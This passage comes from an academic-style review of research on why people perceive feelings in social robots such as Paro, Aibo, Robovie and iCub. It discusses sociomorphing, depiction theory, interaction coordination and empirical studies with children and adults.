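- What people perceive is a non-human capacity, which may resemble a human one closely or hardly at all.
- It arises while people deal with the thing, or watch others deal with it, and it guides what they do next.
- It usually happens before people are conscious of it.
- The thing actually has the feature, as judged by an outside observer.

Seibt and her colleagues describe people's interactions with dogs and robots as asymmetric. With another adult, people assume that both sides have much the same social abilities, and they judge their own actions by how the other will take them. With a dog or a robot they adjust that judgement, often without noticing. In the researchers' example, people can undress in front of a dog without shame. They still treat the dog as company, but they don't expect it to see them as a person would. The researchers expect each kind of asymmetry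 to feel different, so that being in a room with a robot isn't like being there with a cat, a baby or a colleague.

The example is not enough to support their claim, however, because it shows only that people do not credit a dog with every human capacity, which nobody disputed. Someone who undresses in front of the dog without embarrassment may still be sure that it is jealous of the new baby. People can adjust to some of a partner's limits and still imagine that it has human feelings in other respects.

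Seibt describes asymmetry precisely by breaking an interaction into its component processes. Each partner can carry out each process fully or simulate it in one of five ways, which she calls approximating, displaying, mimicking, imitating and replicating. That gives six possibilities for every process, so an interaction with only three processes allows up to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles for the robot alone. Researchers can then say which parts of a greeting, for instance, the robot carries out and which it only displays, instead of just classifying the robot as social or not.

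A robot that follows someone with its gaze shows how this works. Zebrowski and McGraw quote Turkle's account of meeting Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, in the 1990s. When she came into the room, its head turned to follow her. She was embarrassed to find that this made her happy, and she began to compete with another visitor for its attention, although she was sceptical of the project. Cog was doing much less than a person would have been doing.

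| Part of the exchange | A person whose gaze follows you | A robot whose head follows you |
|---|---|---|
| Turns when you move | Yes | Yes |
| Recognises who you are | Usually | Only if engineers have built this in |
| Finds you interesting | Often | Tracking does not require it |
| Knows that you have noticed | Usually | Tracking does not require it |

The robot really did turn, and its movement depended on Turkle's. If she had responded only to this, she would have been sociomorphing. But competing for its attention makes little sense unless that attention is worth having, and treating it as worth having seems to draw on the lower rows of the table.

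Perceiving a social capacity is therefore not the same as attributing a feeling. Someone who strokes Paro more softly because of how it reacts is responding to a capacity it has, but someone who says that Paro is sad is attributing a feeling to it. Because people can only sociomorph what is really there, that remark can be sociomorphing only if Paro is sad. If it isn't, some other process has to explain the remark, and projection is an obvious candidate. Sociomorphing explains well why people turn to a robot, wait for it and make allowances for it, but it explains much less well why they say that it feels.

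The definition of sociomorphing also combines an explanation of why people see a capacity in a robot with a judgment about whether the robot has it. Two people might have exactly the same experience with two different robots, when only the first person's robot has the capacity it appears to have. Only the first person would be sociomorphing, though nothing in their minds differed. Seibt and her colleagues accept that a robot's capacity can be impossible to tell apart from the human one by looking. A researcher must therefore examine the robot as well as the person to know whether someone is sociomorphing.

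Real cases are hard to sort in this way. Sony's robot dog Aibo changed with its owner's training, unlike the Furby, which only seemed to learn. When repairs became impossible, some Japanese families held funerals for their Aibos. One owner said that getting Aibo had been like having a new baby, and that it was not just a robot "because we had to raise it". Zebrowski and McGraw think such owners had recognised capacities peculiar to Aibo, which matched neither a dog's nor a child's. The owner was right that the robot had developed under their care, but also compared it to a baby, as one would expect from somebody who saw a human being in it.

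### Is sociomorphing still measured by human standards?

Bisconti and Possati, in *Sociomorphing and an Actor-Network approach to Social Robotics*, sympathise with the idea but think it repeats the mistake it criticises, because Seibt and her colleagues still rank a robot's capacities by how closely they resemble human ones. Bisconti and Possati think experiments make this worse. Researchers put one person in front of one robot, give the robot a typically human task and then ask about human attributes such as competence. That leaves little chance for a truly nonhuman form of social life to appear.

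Bisconti and Possati propose studying groups instead, using actor-network theory, a sociological approach that treats both people and things as participants that can change a network of relationships. In a nursing home, two residents may stroke Paro together or talk about what it is doing. The robot then changes how they behave towards each other, much as people alter their voices around a baby. The robot matters in such a group to the extent that it draws people together, and one that barely resembles a human might do this well. Bisconti and Possati conclude that anthropomorphising and sociomorphing are "never separable" and are only two aspects of one change in the network.

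The best reply is that researchers can compare a robot with humans even if users don't. A zoologist can measure how closely a chimpanzee's grip resembles a human one without thinking that the chimpanzee is human, or that other chimpanzees see it as human. Similarly, Seibt can grade a robot's gaze by how closely it resembles human gaze while claiming that users perceive it as something else. Bisconti and Possati themselves accept that her framework works for one person with one robot, the setting where people usually call a robot sad or fond of them.

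Two processes can be different even if they always occur together. The fifth mark of sociomorphing gives researchers a way to separate them, at least roughly. They can ask people what a robot noticed or responded to, and compare the answers with what its sensors and programs do. Answers that match would suggest perception, while answers that credit the robot with more than it does would need another explanation. The criticism still applies to questionnaires, though, because if every item asks about a human trait, a person who saw something non-human in the robot has nowhere to record it.

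### Emotion as something partners do together

Damiano and Dumouchel focus on how partners interact rather than on what the person sees. They regard anthropomorphism as a basic mechanism of interaction, and emotion as a matter of what they call affective coordination. On this view, an emotion is more than a private state that one partner has and the other must guess. When two people quarrel, each one's expression changes what the other is ready to do, and they move together towards a fight or a reconciliation. In Andy's case, researchers would need to explain the whole exchange of funny faces and laughter, but not whether the doll felt amused.

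Damiano and Dumouchel report that people recoil from a robot that looks very human but moves unconvincingly, while one that moves convincingly but looks less human causes little discomfort. An object that looks nothing like a human can still draw people into social interaction by coordinating its movements with theirs. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* uses the term "emergent anthropomorphism" for human traits that people see in machines whose makers did not design them to seem human. Damiano and Dumouchel infer that realistic behaviour matters more than a humanlike appearance. That favours engagement, but realistic behaviour is not always contingent on what a person does, since a recording can be very realistic without responding to anyone.

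The philosophers Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo developed a related idea, participatory sense-making. It belongs to enactivism, a school that understands the mind through a living being's activity in its surroundings. Their standard example is two people who meet in a corridor. Each steps aside to let the other pass, but both step the same way, and then they do it again. Neither wants this to happen, and neither one's intentions explain it. The interaction keeps itself going for a while and gives each step a meaning it would not have had alone.

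Zebrowski and McGraw describe an experiment by Malika Auvray and colleagues that isolates the effect. Two people who could not see each other each moved a marker along a line on a computer. They felt a touch whenever their marker crossed the other person's marker, a fixed object, or a lure that copied the other person's movements. Only one person felt a touch when a marker crossed a lure, but when the two markers crossed, both people felt it and turned back, so they kept meeting. They found each other more often than not, though every touch felt the same.

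People could tell they had found someone because the other person responded to their movement. The lure's movement was as lifelike as that of the person it copied, but the lure did not turn back when they touched it. This is good evidence that people use contingent behaviour to detect a partner. But someone could easily program a marker to turn back whenever something touched it, and people would presumably find that one too. The experiment therefore does not show that the partner has to be alive.

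A second experiment suggests that coordination alone does not make people see a mind. Kyle Reed and colleagues asked people to move a handle so that a mark landed on a target, either alone or with their handle linked to another person's. Pairs were faster than individuals, even though the two people often pushed against each other. According to Zebrowski and McGraw, the participants did not know whether they were working alone or with a partner. If so, two people can coordinate well without attributing feelings, or anything else, to each other. Successful coordination alone would then not explain why Paro seems sad.

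### When only one side has something to lose

De Jaegher and Di Paolo's theory was made for living things. An organism has to keep itself going, so some things are good or bad for it, which gives its world meaning. As Zebrowski and McGraw put it, "I need food, and I also need a friend." An interaction counts as participatory sense-making only if both partners are autonomous in this sense and remain so throughout. Engineers call a robot autonomous when it works without supervision, which is a much weaker condition. Zebrowski and McGraw accept that no robot yet meets the enactivist condition, and that Aibo clearly did not.

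The philosopher Mark Bickhard reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument, in a chapter that Hakli and Seibt summarise. People who share a situation settle into conventions about it without thinking, and they repair these conventions when they break down. Bickhard argues that only an agent with a "stake in the world" can do this, and that only systems that must maintain themselves to keep existing, as organisms must, have such a stake. He does not rule out building a robot that has one, but he thinks present robots only simulate social behaviour. Di Paolo has suggested a less demanding possibility, in which a machine that is not alive might still have a way of life by acquiring habits that it tends to preserve.

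A person can coordinate with a robot, or even a simple toy, if coordination means only that each partner's next move depends on the other's last one. This is possible even though only the person has anything at stake. Present robots cannot take part if coordination requires that both partners can gain or lose by how things go.

The weaker kind is enough to explain why people attribute feelings to robots, because a person can respond only to what the robot does and to what they believe about it. But it is not enough to show that both sides feel an emotion. Two friends who quarrel and make up could both have been hurt, whereas Andy may be the only one who feels anything when he and his doll exchange a funny face and a laugh, even though the pattern is the same.

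Comparisons with animals tend to hide this difference. Zebrowski's dog steals things, waits until she is watching and then runs away, and the angrier she gets, the more it seems to enjoy the chase. The two are unequal partners, but the dog has something to gain too. So does a baby, even though adults attribute thoughts to it that it does not yet have. In both of these usual examples of asymmetric social life, the weaker partner can be pleased or distressed. They show that partners can be very unequal, but not that one can have nothing at stake.

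Schleidgen and Friedrich (2022), in *Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics*, reject the idea of asymmetric sociality. They argue that acting jointly requires partners to understand each other well enough to predict what the other will do. Attributing understanding to a robot creates only a "one-way relation", in which people project their own values and abilities onto it. They also think a looser concept for robots would either lower accepted moral standards or create a double standard.

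Their warning is reasonable when someone concludes that a robot understands us because we interact with it. But the worry about moral standards can't settle a question about psychology. People may respond to a robot's actual timing even if it would be unwise to call the result a joint action. A person and a robot can also respond to each other's behaviour when only the person understands the other. Whether a relationship with people could itself give a robot moral status, as relational views hold, is a separate question.

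Damiano and Dumouchel use the idea of coordination to answer Turkle, who objects that social robots cheat people by offering a relationship they can't provide, and who holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling". They reply that her criticism treats people's attributions of feeling as false beliefs, whereas they see these attributions as part of how people interact. If someone who comforts a robot is carrying on an exchange and not stating a fact, the robot has not necessarily deceived them. This defence works only for people who don't believe what they say, so it is weakest for the people Turkle worries about most, such as the depressed woman who, by Turkle's account, believed what she told Paro.

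## Do people who say a robot has feelings believe it?

People who comfort a robot may only be playing along, as they do when they cry at a film. The psychologist Herbert Clark and the human–robot interaction researcher Kerstin Fischer develop this third explanation in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023). They argue that people treat a social robot as the depiction of a character, as they would a puppet, and join in the pretence that the character is in the room.

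Clark and Fischer want to explain why people talk socially to things they know are machines. In one of their recordings, an armless, English-speaking robot called Smooth offers water to three Danish adults. When it says "Cheers!", a woman they call Beth says "Cheers" back and lifts her glass. A moment later she tilts her head towards a companion and speaks to him in Danish, which Clark and Fischer think would be very rude if the robot were a person. Neither companion ever answers the robot.

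### One robot dog, three scenes

According to Clark and Fischer, people can look at any depiction in three ways, which they call scenes. Sony's robot dog Aibo shows how this works:

- The base scene is the raw machinery, including a battery and a power switch on the back of the neck.
- The depiction proper is whatever in that machinery portrays a dog, such as its shape, its bark, its wagging tail, and eyes that turn green for happiness and red for sadness.
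- The scene depicted is what the owner imagines, which is a dog called Aibo that is happy or sad.

The parts of each scene correspond to parts of the next, so a red light in the machine stands for a sad look in the dog's eyes. People also know which parts to ignore. Nobody looking at Michelangelo's *David* thinks the pigeon droppings are part of the warrior, and Aibo's owners don't imagine a dog with a switch in its neck.

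The audience of Hamlet imagines being in Denmark but can only watch what happens there. A puppet or a robot brings a character into the audience's own surroundings, where people can talk to it and it can do real things. When someone plays football with the humanoid robot Asimo, for example, the other player is imaginary but the ball really moves.

Suppose Aibo's eyes turn red, and its owner strokes it, tells it not to be sad, then switches it off and goes to bed. It would be strange to treat an animal this way if the owner believed it was suffering. The behaviour makes sense on Clark and Fischer's account, because the owner comforts the character and switches off the machine. The owner can keep up the pretence by saying that the dog has fallen asleep. Andy may have been doing something similar with his doll in the nursing home.

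Clark and Fischer cite a study by Batya Friedman and colleagues of an online forum for Aibo owners. Owners wrote that Aibo got angry or distressed, and one wrote of caring about him "as a pal". Yet 75 per cent of the postings also contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer". Clark and Fischer conclude that the owners distinguished the machine from the character. But an owner could know that Aibo runs on a battery and still believe that it has feelings, so the postings are also consistent with sincere belief.

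On this account, either projection or engagement could explain why the owner sees sadness in the robot, and the owner may be pretending in either case.

People also differ in how willing they are to join in. When Aibo greeted people in one of Fischer's studies, some asked in return how it was, while one paused for two seconds and told it to go straight. Among children who met a humanoid robot called Robovie, 97 per cent returned its greeting. In the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78 per cent of people returned a greeting from the robot Smooth, while in a laboratory study only 40 per cent returned one from a robotic wheelchair. Clark and Fischer cite these differences as evidence against the media equation, an older theory that people respond socially to machines automatically. The figures show that people can decline to answer a robot, but not that they can choose how it strikes them, since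 someone may find a robot eerily alive and still refuse to say hello.

### Feelings, but for sale

Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged 9 to 15 spend fifteen minutes with a robot called Robovie and then asked them 40 questions about it. Sixty per cent said that Robovie had feelings, and 89 per cent said that a person could sell it, so at least 49 per cent must have said both.

Clark and Fischer think that the children took "Robovie" to mean the character when they said that Robovie had feelings, and the machine when they said that someone could sell it.

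In *The second-order problem of other minds*, a commentary published with the article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Ori Friedman and Arber Tasimi point out the simpler possibility that the children thought of Robovie as a real being with limited abilities and rights. People buy and sell dogs, and hold owners liable for the harm their dogs do, without thinking that dogs are depictions. If the children thought of Robovie as a real being, they meant the same thing by "Robovie" both times, and 60 per cent of them believed that it had feelings.

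The same point weakens the example of Beth. Adults often talk over the heads of babies and dogs, yet they sincerely believe that babies and dogs have feelings.

When asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14 per cent of the children said yes, 48 per cent said no, and 38 per cent would not say either. One said that it was "half living, half not". Some researchers conclude that children are forming a new category between person and thing. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch cite a study in which children aged 6 to 10 thought that voice assistants had features of both humans and artefacts. Clark and Fischer see no need for a new category, because people have already spent thousands of hours with plays, films and puppets. "Half living" could describe a character played by a machine, but a child who was unsure might use the same words.

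### When feelings lead to action

In *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots as depictions*, Blatter and Weber-Guskar (2023) argue that if robots were depictions, people's feelings for them would not lead them to act, just as a frightened cinema audience stays in its seats. Clark and Fischer seem to agree. They imagine a woman called Amy who sees a forklift truck injure a man, and say she would rush to help him but would take her time about reporting the same damage to the robot Asimo.

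Blatter and Weber-Guskar reply that this is a guess about what Amy would do, and that real people have done much more for robots. Some refuse to strike or switch off a robot. Soldiers have risked their lives to save the robots they work with and held a funeral for a broken mine-disposal robot.

They also suggest two ways to defend the depiction account. People may be able to distinguish the three scenes in thought but not in their emotional reactions, especially when the robot is physically present. Several studies found more empathy or trust towards a robot in the room than towards a simulated or remote one. Alternatively, seeing damage to something shaped like a body part may upset people whether or not they imagine a character.

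The soldiers' behaviour shows that they care about the robots, but it doesn't necessarily mean they believe the robots have feelings. A robot that clears mines protects the people who work with it, so they have a reason to rescue it even if it feels nothing. A funeral can express grief or a squad's sense of humour without anyone believing that the robot could suffer.

In *People treat social robots as real social agents*, Eng, Yam and Gray rely on a different kind of behaviour. They cite an experiment in which participants interacted with a robotic cat and then had to switch it off, knowing that this would wipe its memories and personality. When the cat pleaded with them, people argued back, and one said, "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!" Eng and colleagues conclude that people treat such a robot as a true social agent.

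But people talk to fictional characters too. Richard Gerrig, another commentator, describes people watching a scene from Hitchcock's *Marnie* in which Marnie, a thief, tiptoes past a cleaner while her shoes slip out of her coat pockets. One viewer told Marnie to hold the shoes, warned her repeatedly that one would fall, and crowed when it did. Gerrig thinks this viewer was not pretending, because in the moment they really behaved as if Marnie could hear. After brief reflection, they would have admitted that she couldn't. Someone who apologizes to a robotic cat may likewise not believe that it has feelings.

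Eng and colleagues' own comparison supports this reading, because it suggests that people can react to something as if it were real without believing that it is. They say that visitors to a haunted house know the werewolves are actors but scream anyway, so the idea of a depiction hardly matters once a werewolf gives chase. Clark and Fischer allow for such reactions. They say that people must interpret speech and gestures as they happen, and that they do so largely automatically. Joining in a pretence may therefore feel nothing like deciding to play a game.

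### Do people need to pretend at all?

Bigman, Surdel and Ferguson think the idea of pretence is unnecessary. People attribute traits to one another more or less readily depending on the person and the situation. If they judge robots the same way, one process explains why some people greet a robot and others don't, and why the same person may treat it as a partner one minute and as a machine the next. This explanation is close to Epley and colleagues' theory and has the advantage of simplicity.

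Bigman and colleagues admit that their account doesn't explain why people sometimes seem to suspend their disbelief on purpose. They also accept that people may sometimes treat robots as depictions, and suggest, though they haven't tested this, that people do so less the more mind they see in the robot.

Pretence also requires people to know that something is not real. A ventriloquist sits in plain view beside the dummy, but whoever controls a robot is usually out of sight. Caruana and Cross note that experimenters often tell participants a robot is working by itself when a hidden person is operating it. Caruana and Cross expect young children, old people and people with intellectual disabilities to be more likely to overestimate a robot's independence.

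Some findings with children support this. Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois asked children whether a biological part, such as a heart, or a mechanical one, such as gears, belonged inside the humanoid robot Nao. Five-year-olds chose the mechanical parts, but three-year-olds chose both kinds equally often. A three-year-old who isn't sure that Nao is a machine can hardly be treating it as a machine that portrays a person. The depiction account therefore fits the adults at a drinks reception better than the depressed woman who comforted Paro.

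People's attitudes can also change during an interaction. Förster, Broz and Neerincx describe a man who taught words to Deechee, a childlike robot, after researchers told him to talk to it as if it were two years old. At first, when the robot frowned, he told it that it didn't like the shape he was holding. Then he decided that its learning program would do better with single words, and used only those for several sessions. But when the robot began to say "done" at the wrong moments, he went back to full sentences and told it, "you don't say done". Förster and colleagues think that the interaction led him to treat Deechee as a being with wants or emotions, despite his plan. He may also just have been correcting its output, without believing that it had either.

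The commentary *Depiction as possible phase in the dynamics of sociomorphing* combines Clark and Fischer's account with Seibt's by treating depiction as one possible phase of sociomorphing. An Aibo owner might at first only pretend that the robot dog knows its name. But Aibo can recognise its name, and once the owner has noticed this and come to rely on it, that part is no longer pretence. The owner could still be pretending that Aibo is sad. If this is right, asking whether people pretend with robots is too crude, because the answer may differ between capacities and change over time.

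### What would count against the account?

Christoph Bartneck, a researcher in human–robot interaction, complains that Clark and Fischer's theory has too many concepts and that they don't specify exactly how the concepts are related. He would like to see the theory in mathematical form because he doubts that anyone could test it otherwise. Few theories in psychology would meet that standard, but he is right that the account fits almost anything a person might do. On their account, someone who greets the robot is playing along, someone who ignores it has declined to play, and someone who does both has switched scenes.

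Friedman and Tasimi explain why it is hard to find behaviour that would show whether people believe a robot has feelings or are only pretending. People who pretend usually hold back at some point. Children who pretend to eat plastic fruit, for example, don't bite into it. People also hold back with robots, for instance by not calling an ambulance when one breaks. But they might do the same if they believed the robot was a real being with few abilities and little moral importance.

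Sincere believers should be easier to recognise. People who argue that robots should have rights for the robots' own sake, and not to protect property or discourage cruelty to humans, probably aren't pretending. Bigman and colleagues mention a well-known case of this kind, though it concerns a chatbot. In 2022, a Google engineer said publicly that the company's system was sentient.

A more direct test would be to ask about the machine and the character separately. People are treating the robot as a depiction if they say that Aibo the dog is sad but the device feels nothing, and not if they say that the device itself is sad. The test works only if people can say which of these they are doing.

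### Asking people and measuring them

Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, doubts that people can accurately describe how they see a robot. They may not have thought about it until an interviewer asks, and they then have to answer from memory about an interaction they were busy keeping up with. Some may also answer as if they were still pretending with the robot, while others answer about the machine itself. Rueben adds that researchers who study the question still disagree about the right description, so it would be surprising if a participant could supply it on the spot.

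Other methods avoid some of these problems, but each has its own.

| Method | What researchers learn | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | What people say about the robot when someone asks | Whether they mean the machine or the character |
| Rating scale | How much of a capacity people are willing to ascribe | Whether a middling score means a weak feeling, a doubtful belief or half-hearted play |
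| InStance test | Whether people prefer a mental or a mechanical explanation of what the robot did | Whether they think that it feels anything |
| Bodily arousal | Whether a scene moved people | What they believed while it moved them |

Bodily measures are attractive because people can't easily fake them. Before their brain-imaging experiment, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2013) measured people's arousal while they watched similar videos of the toy dinosaur Pleo. Those who saw the violent video were more aroused, and said afterwards that they felt more pity for Pleo and more anger at the man.

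Clark and Fischer compare this with an experiment in which 150 women watched five minutes of the film *Steel Magnolias*, including a mother's grief at her daughter's funeral. About a fifth of them cried, and the rest showed bodily changes consistent with sadness. Presumably none of them thought the actress had lost a child. Arousal can therefore show that a response is sincere, but not that the person believes what they are responding to is real.

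The InStance test is named after the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Taking this stance means treating something as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what is sensible given those. People can also base predictions on the laws of physics or on what the thing was designed to do, but the intentional stance is by far the easiest way to play against a chess program. A player who assumes the program wants to win and sees the threat to its queen will expect it to protect the queen, and will usually be right without knowing anything about its code.

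Serena Marchesi and colleagues published the test in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019). Each item shows the robot iCub in a short series of pictures, and people move a slider towards whichever of two descriptions they think fits better. If the robot leans towards another player's cards, for example, one description might be that it wants to cheat and the other that it has lost its balance. The average was about 41 on a scale from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental), so people leaned slightly towards the mechanical descriptions but often accepted the mental ones.

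A high score on the InStance test is weak evidence that people believe a robot is sentient. Someone who picks "it wants to cheat" need not think that iCub would enjoy winning. Taking the intentional stance means attributing beliefs and desires, which belong with agency rather than feeling, and a chess player can take it toward a program without worrying that the program will be hurt when it loses. Dennett thought that if the stance reliably predicts what a thing does, the thing really has beliefs. Even someone who agrees would need a further reason to think that it has feelings.

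### Seeming to feel and feeling

A robot can seem to have feelings to someone who neither believes that it does nor is pretending that it does, and this may be more common than either belief or pretence. In a familiar optical illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them and knows that they are the same length.

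A robot could seem sad in the same way. Blatter and Weber-Guskar come close to this view when they note that philosophers often compare emotions to perception, which doesn't always change when people learn that it is wrong. If Paro whimpers and lowers its head, it may look sad to a nurse who is certain that it feels nothing. It would look equally sad to her whether she played along by stroking it or put it back on its charger.

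A person can say that a robot seems to have feelings and still believe that it has none. Many questionnaires don't distinguish between the two claims. For instance, the people who told Chin and colleagues that an untouched robot was feeling "sad" may have meant only that its face looked sad. Researchers in a month-long trial with an AI system asked separately about how the system seemed and what participants believed about it.

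To find out what people explicitly believe, researchers have to ask them in plain terms and away from any particular robot. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates. For 2024, the median answer was 1 per cent among the researchers and 5 per cent among the public. For 2034, it was 25 per cent and 30 per cent.

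These questions covered AI systems of every kind, and none of the respondents were interacting with a robot when they answered. Still, the answers make it unlikely that most people who call a robot sad firmly believe it is sentient. They also don't show that people are certain it isn't. Someone might stroke a robot just in case, because they think there is a one in twenty chance that it can feel, without being convinced that it does or pretending that it does.

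## What happens when people meet a robot or live with one?

People who rate a robot from a picture or video never find out how it would respond to them. Other researchers have put people in a room with a robot or sent them home with one, but it is hard to tell from such studies how the contact itself affects what people think of the robot. A child who has just played with a robot may say that it has feelings, but might have said the same after seeing a photograph. Researchers need to question people both before and after the meeting, or compare them with people who met a robot that behaved differently, and the two best-known studies of first meetings did neither.

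### Sixty children and two unreliable robots

In the summer of 2001, Turkle and colleagues introduced sixty children to Kismet and Cog at MIT. They give the ages as 8 to 13, although several children they describe were five to seven. Kismet was a head with paper ears, red rubber lips and false eyelashes, and it behaved like a baby who can't yet talk. It seemed to look people in the eye, changed its expression, babbled, and could sometimes repeat a word. Cog was a humanoid torso that turned towards people and copied their arm movements. Each child played individually with a robot for about twenty minutes, with researchers in the room, and then came back for a group session.

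The robots often failed. Kismet had trouble hearing, speaking or following people's eyes, and one of Cog's arms did not work at all. The children said that Kismet was deaf, shy, ill, asleep or too young to understand, and rarely treated the failures as faults in a machine. When a broken microphone made Kismet produce nonsense, Chi, six, decided that it was speaking Korean, a language Chi did not know. When Cog, which could not speak, raised its arm, Mort, five, thought it was using sign language.

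Many of the children's explanations were about whether the robot liked them. If Kismet said a child's name, the children took this as proof that it liked that child, and they argued and felt hurt when it said somebody else's. Jonathan, eight, whose older brothers beat him up, concluded that Kismet had stopped talking to him because it liked his brothers better. Eugene, also eight, repeatedly asked it to say "I love you" and looked ready to cry when it stayed silent. A few minutes later Kismet made a noise, and he decided with great relief that it had said the words.

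Turkle and colleagues argue that the demands such robots make inhibit projection. But a boy who hears "I love you" in babble is plainly projecting, as people do with inkblots, although these robots, unlike inkblots, sometimes responded. Perhaps an occasional well-timed response is enough to make a child find meaning in everything that follows. The breakdowns could have allowed a rough test of this, because the robots worked better for some children than for others. But the study was exploratory, and Turkle and colleagues don't report that comparison or say how many children gave each explanation.

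Brian Scassellati, who led Cog's development, thought it was wrong for children to leave the laboratory believing that Cog was a living creature. After thirty of the children had played with the robot, he showed them the computers that helped run it and the monitors that displayed what it saw, and let them control its movements. This had very little visible effect on how they saw Cog, except that the few who had treated it as a mechanism from the start became more settled in that view.

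Blair, nine, had said that Cog was alive because it moved on its own. By that test, it should have seemed less alive when she controlled its movements from a computer, but she said that it felt more alive, "maybe because this time I got to move it". She also thought that Cog's broken arm had hurt its feelings.

Turkle and colleagues conclude that the children's sense of a relationship mattered more to them than any explanation of the machinery. They compare Scassellati's demonstration of how Cog worked to telling a child that a best friend's mind is made up of electrical impulses and chemical reactions. A child can accept a full account of how a friend's brain works and still believe, correctly, that the friend has feelings. Similarly, showing the children how Cog worked did not by itself give them evidence that it felt nothing.

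### Robovie goes into the closet

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes nearly identical sessions in which ninety children, thirty each aged 9, 12 and 15, met Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. Robovie shook hands with the child, talked about the coral in an aquarium, and asked for help with a ball that was in its way. It also complimented the child on their orange shoes, although the shoes were not orange, and 58 per cent of the children did not correct it. Many said later that they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward. After a round of the guessing game "I Spy", Robovie asked for a hug, and 94 per cent of the children hugged it.

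During the next round, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie it had to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. When the experimenter said Robovie was just a robot and this didn't matter to it, Robovie replied that its feelings were hurt. At the closet door, it said it was scared of being alone in the dark. An interviewer then questioned the child for fifty minutes.

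| Percentage of children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93 | 73 | 70 | 79 |
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Robovie can be their friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| It was unfair to stop Robovie's turn | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
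| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Robovie should be paid for teaching | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| Robovie should be allowed to vote | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |

The researchers controlled Robovie over a wireless network, partly because the script was beyond what the robot could do alone and partly to give every child the same session. So the children were responding to people who spoke and acted through a robot. When the interviewer mentioned another child who thought that somebody at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie, 81 per cent disagreed. The children's answers about Robovie show what children may think of a robot that can behave like this, but not what they would have thought of Robovie acting on its own.

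Robovie also told the children that it had feelings. A child who later said Robovie had feelings may have inferred this from the whole encounter or simply believed what the robot said. Kahn and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had no group of children who met a Robovie that went into the closet without speaking. They also had no group that answered the same questions after only watching a video, so they could not isolate the effect of meeting the robot.

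Kahn and colleagues also asked the children to imagine a person or a broom being put in the closet. Ninety-eight per cent of the children said it would be wrong to do this to a person, 54 per cent said it was wrong to do it to Robovie, and all of them said it would be fine to do it to a broom. The researchers also applied a stricter test that counted an objection as moral only if the child appealed to fairness or welfare and thought the act would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time. On this test, 31 per cent of the children objected morally to Robovie's treatment and 74 per cent to the same treatment of a person. Since almost all of them had said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, the test probably misses some sincere moral objections, and the figure for Robovie may be too low as well.

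The answers about liberty are harder to interpret. Only 11 per cent of the children denied that a person could sell Robovie. But Kahn and colleagues also asked them to imagine aliens landing on an Earth that had robots and no humans. In that case, 63 per cent said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell Robovie, and 79 per cent said it would be wrong to crush it for recycling. The researchers designed this story to exclude human interests, and it may have done so, but they also changed the wording. The interviewer asked whether a person "can" sell Robovie, but whether it was "all right" for aliens to do it. A child might know that people can sell robots without thinking it is all right.

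Crediting Robovie with a mind did not always go with moral concern for it. Kahn and colleagues used a statistical method to group the children by how similar their answers were, which produced four groups. One group of 28 rated Robovie highly as a thinking, feeling and social being but scored only moderately on the moral questions. Another group of eight averaged a high 10.3 out of 14 on the moral questions but only 1.6 out of 4 on the questions about its mind. The second group is small, and this kind of analysis will find groups in almost any data. Still, these eight children seem to have objected to how people treated Robovie, or might treat it, without thinking it had much of a mind.

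Kahn and colleagues also answer an early version of Clark's view that people only pretend with robots. They point out that the children stuck to their answers for about an hour, even when the interviewer pressed them to explain. This is weak evidence, because people can keep up a pretence for much longer. A study by Rachel Severson gives them better support. She asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend when they said, for example, that the toy dinosaur Pleo could feel their touch. She concluded that the children who attributed social and moral qualities to Pleo were not pretending, although the same question did reveal pretence about a stuffed animal. Children could be too absorbed in a game to notice that they are pretending, but then they should have failed to notice it with the stuffed animal too.

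In a study by Gail Melson and colleagues, 76 per cent of children granted moral standing to the robot dog Aibo, compared with 86 per cent for a live dog. But two of the five moral questions asked whether it was acceptable to throw Aibo in the garbage or destroy it. Kahn and colleagues note that someone could object to doing that to an expensive computer simply because it would be a waste.

### Closer to a robot that does not respond

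Asking people the same questions before and after they meet a robot better shows what the meeting changed. Ren, Eldardeer and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot*, did this with iCub, a child-sized humanoid with touch sensors over much of its body. They studied where and how people touch a robot to express emotion, and also measured what people thought of it. They analysed data from thirty adults, nearly all Italian.

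Each person answered a first questionnaire. iCub then made eye contact, waved and explained the task. The person had 72 turns of ten seconds each, twelve minutes in total, to express something to it by touch, such as love, anger, comfort or gratitude. iCub did not react to the touches, except to say something neutral after each one, such as "Expression received, next one". The researchers had told people in advance that it would not respond to their touch.

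People nevertheless felt closer to iCub afterwards. They showed how close they felt by choosing one of seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. The average rose from 3.13 to 3.87, or 0.64 standard deviations of the individual changes (p = 0.002). Nine people also changed which social role they thought suited iCub best, and six of them moved from a more distant role, such as stranger or neighbour, to friend.

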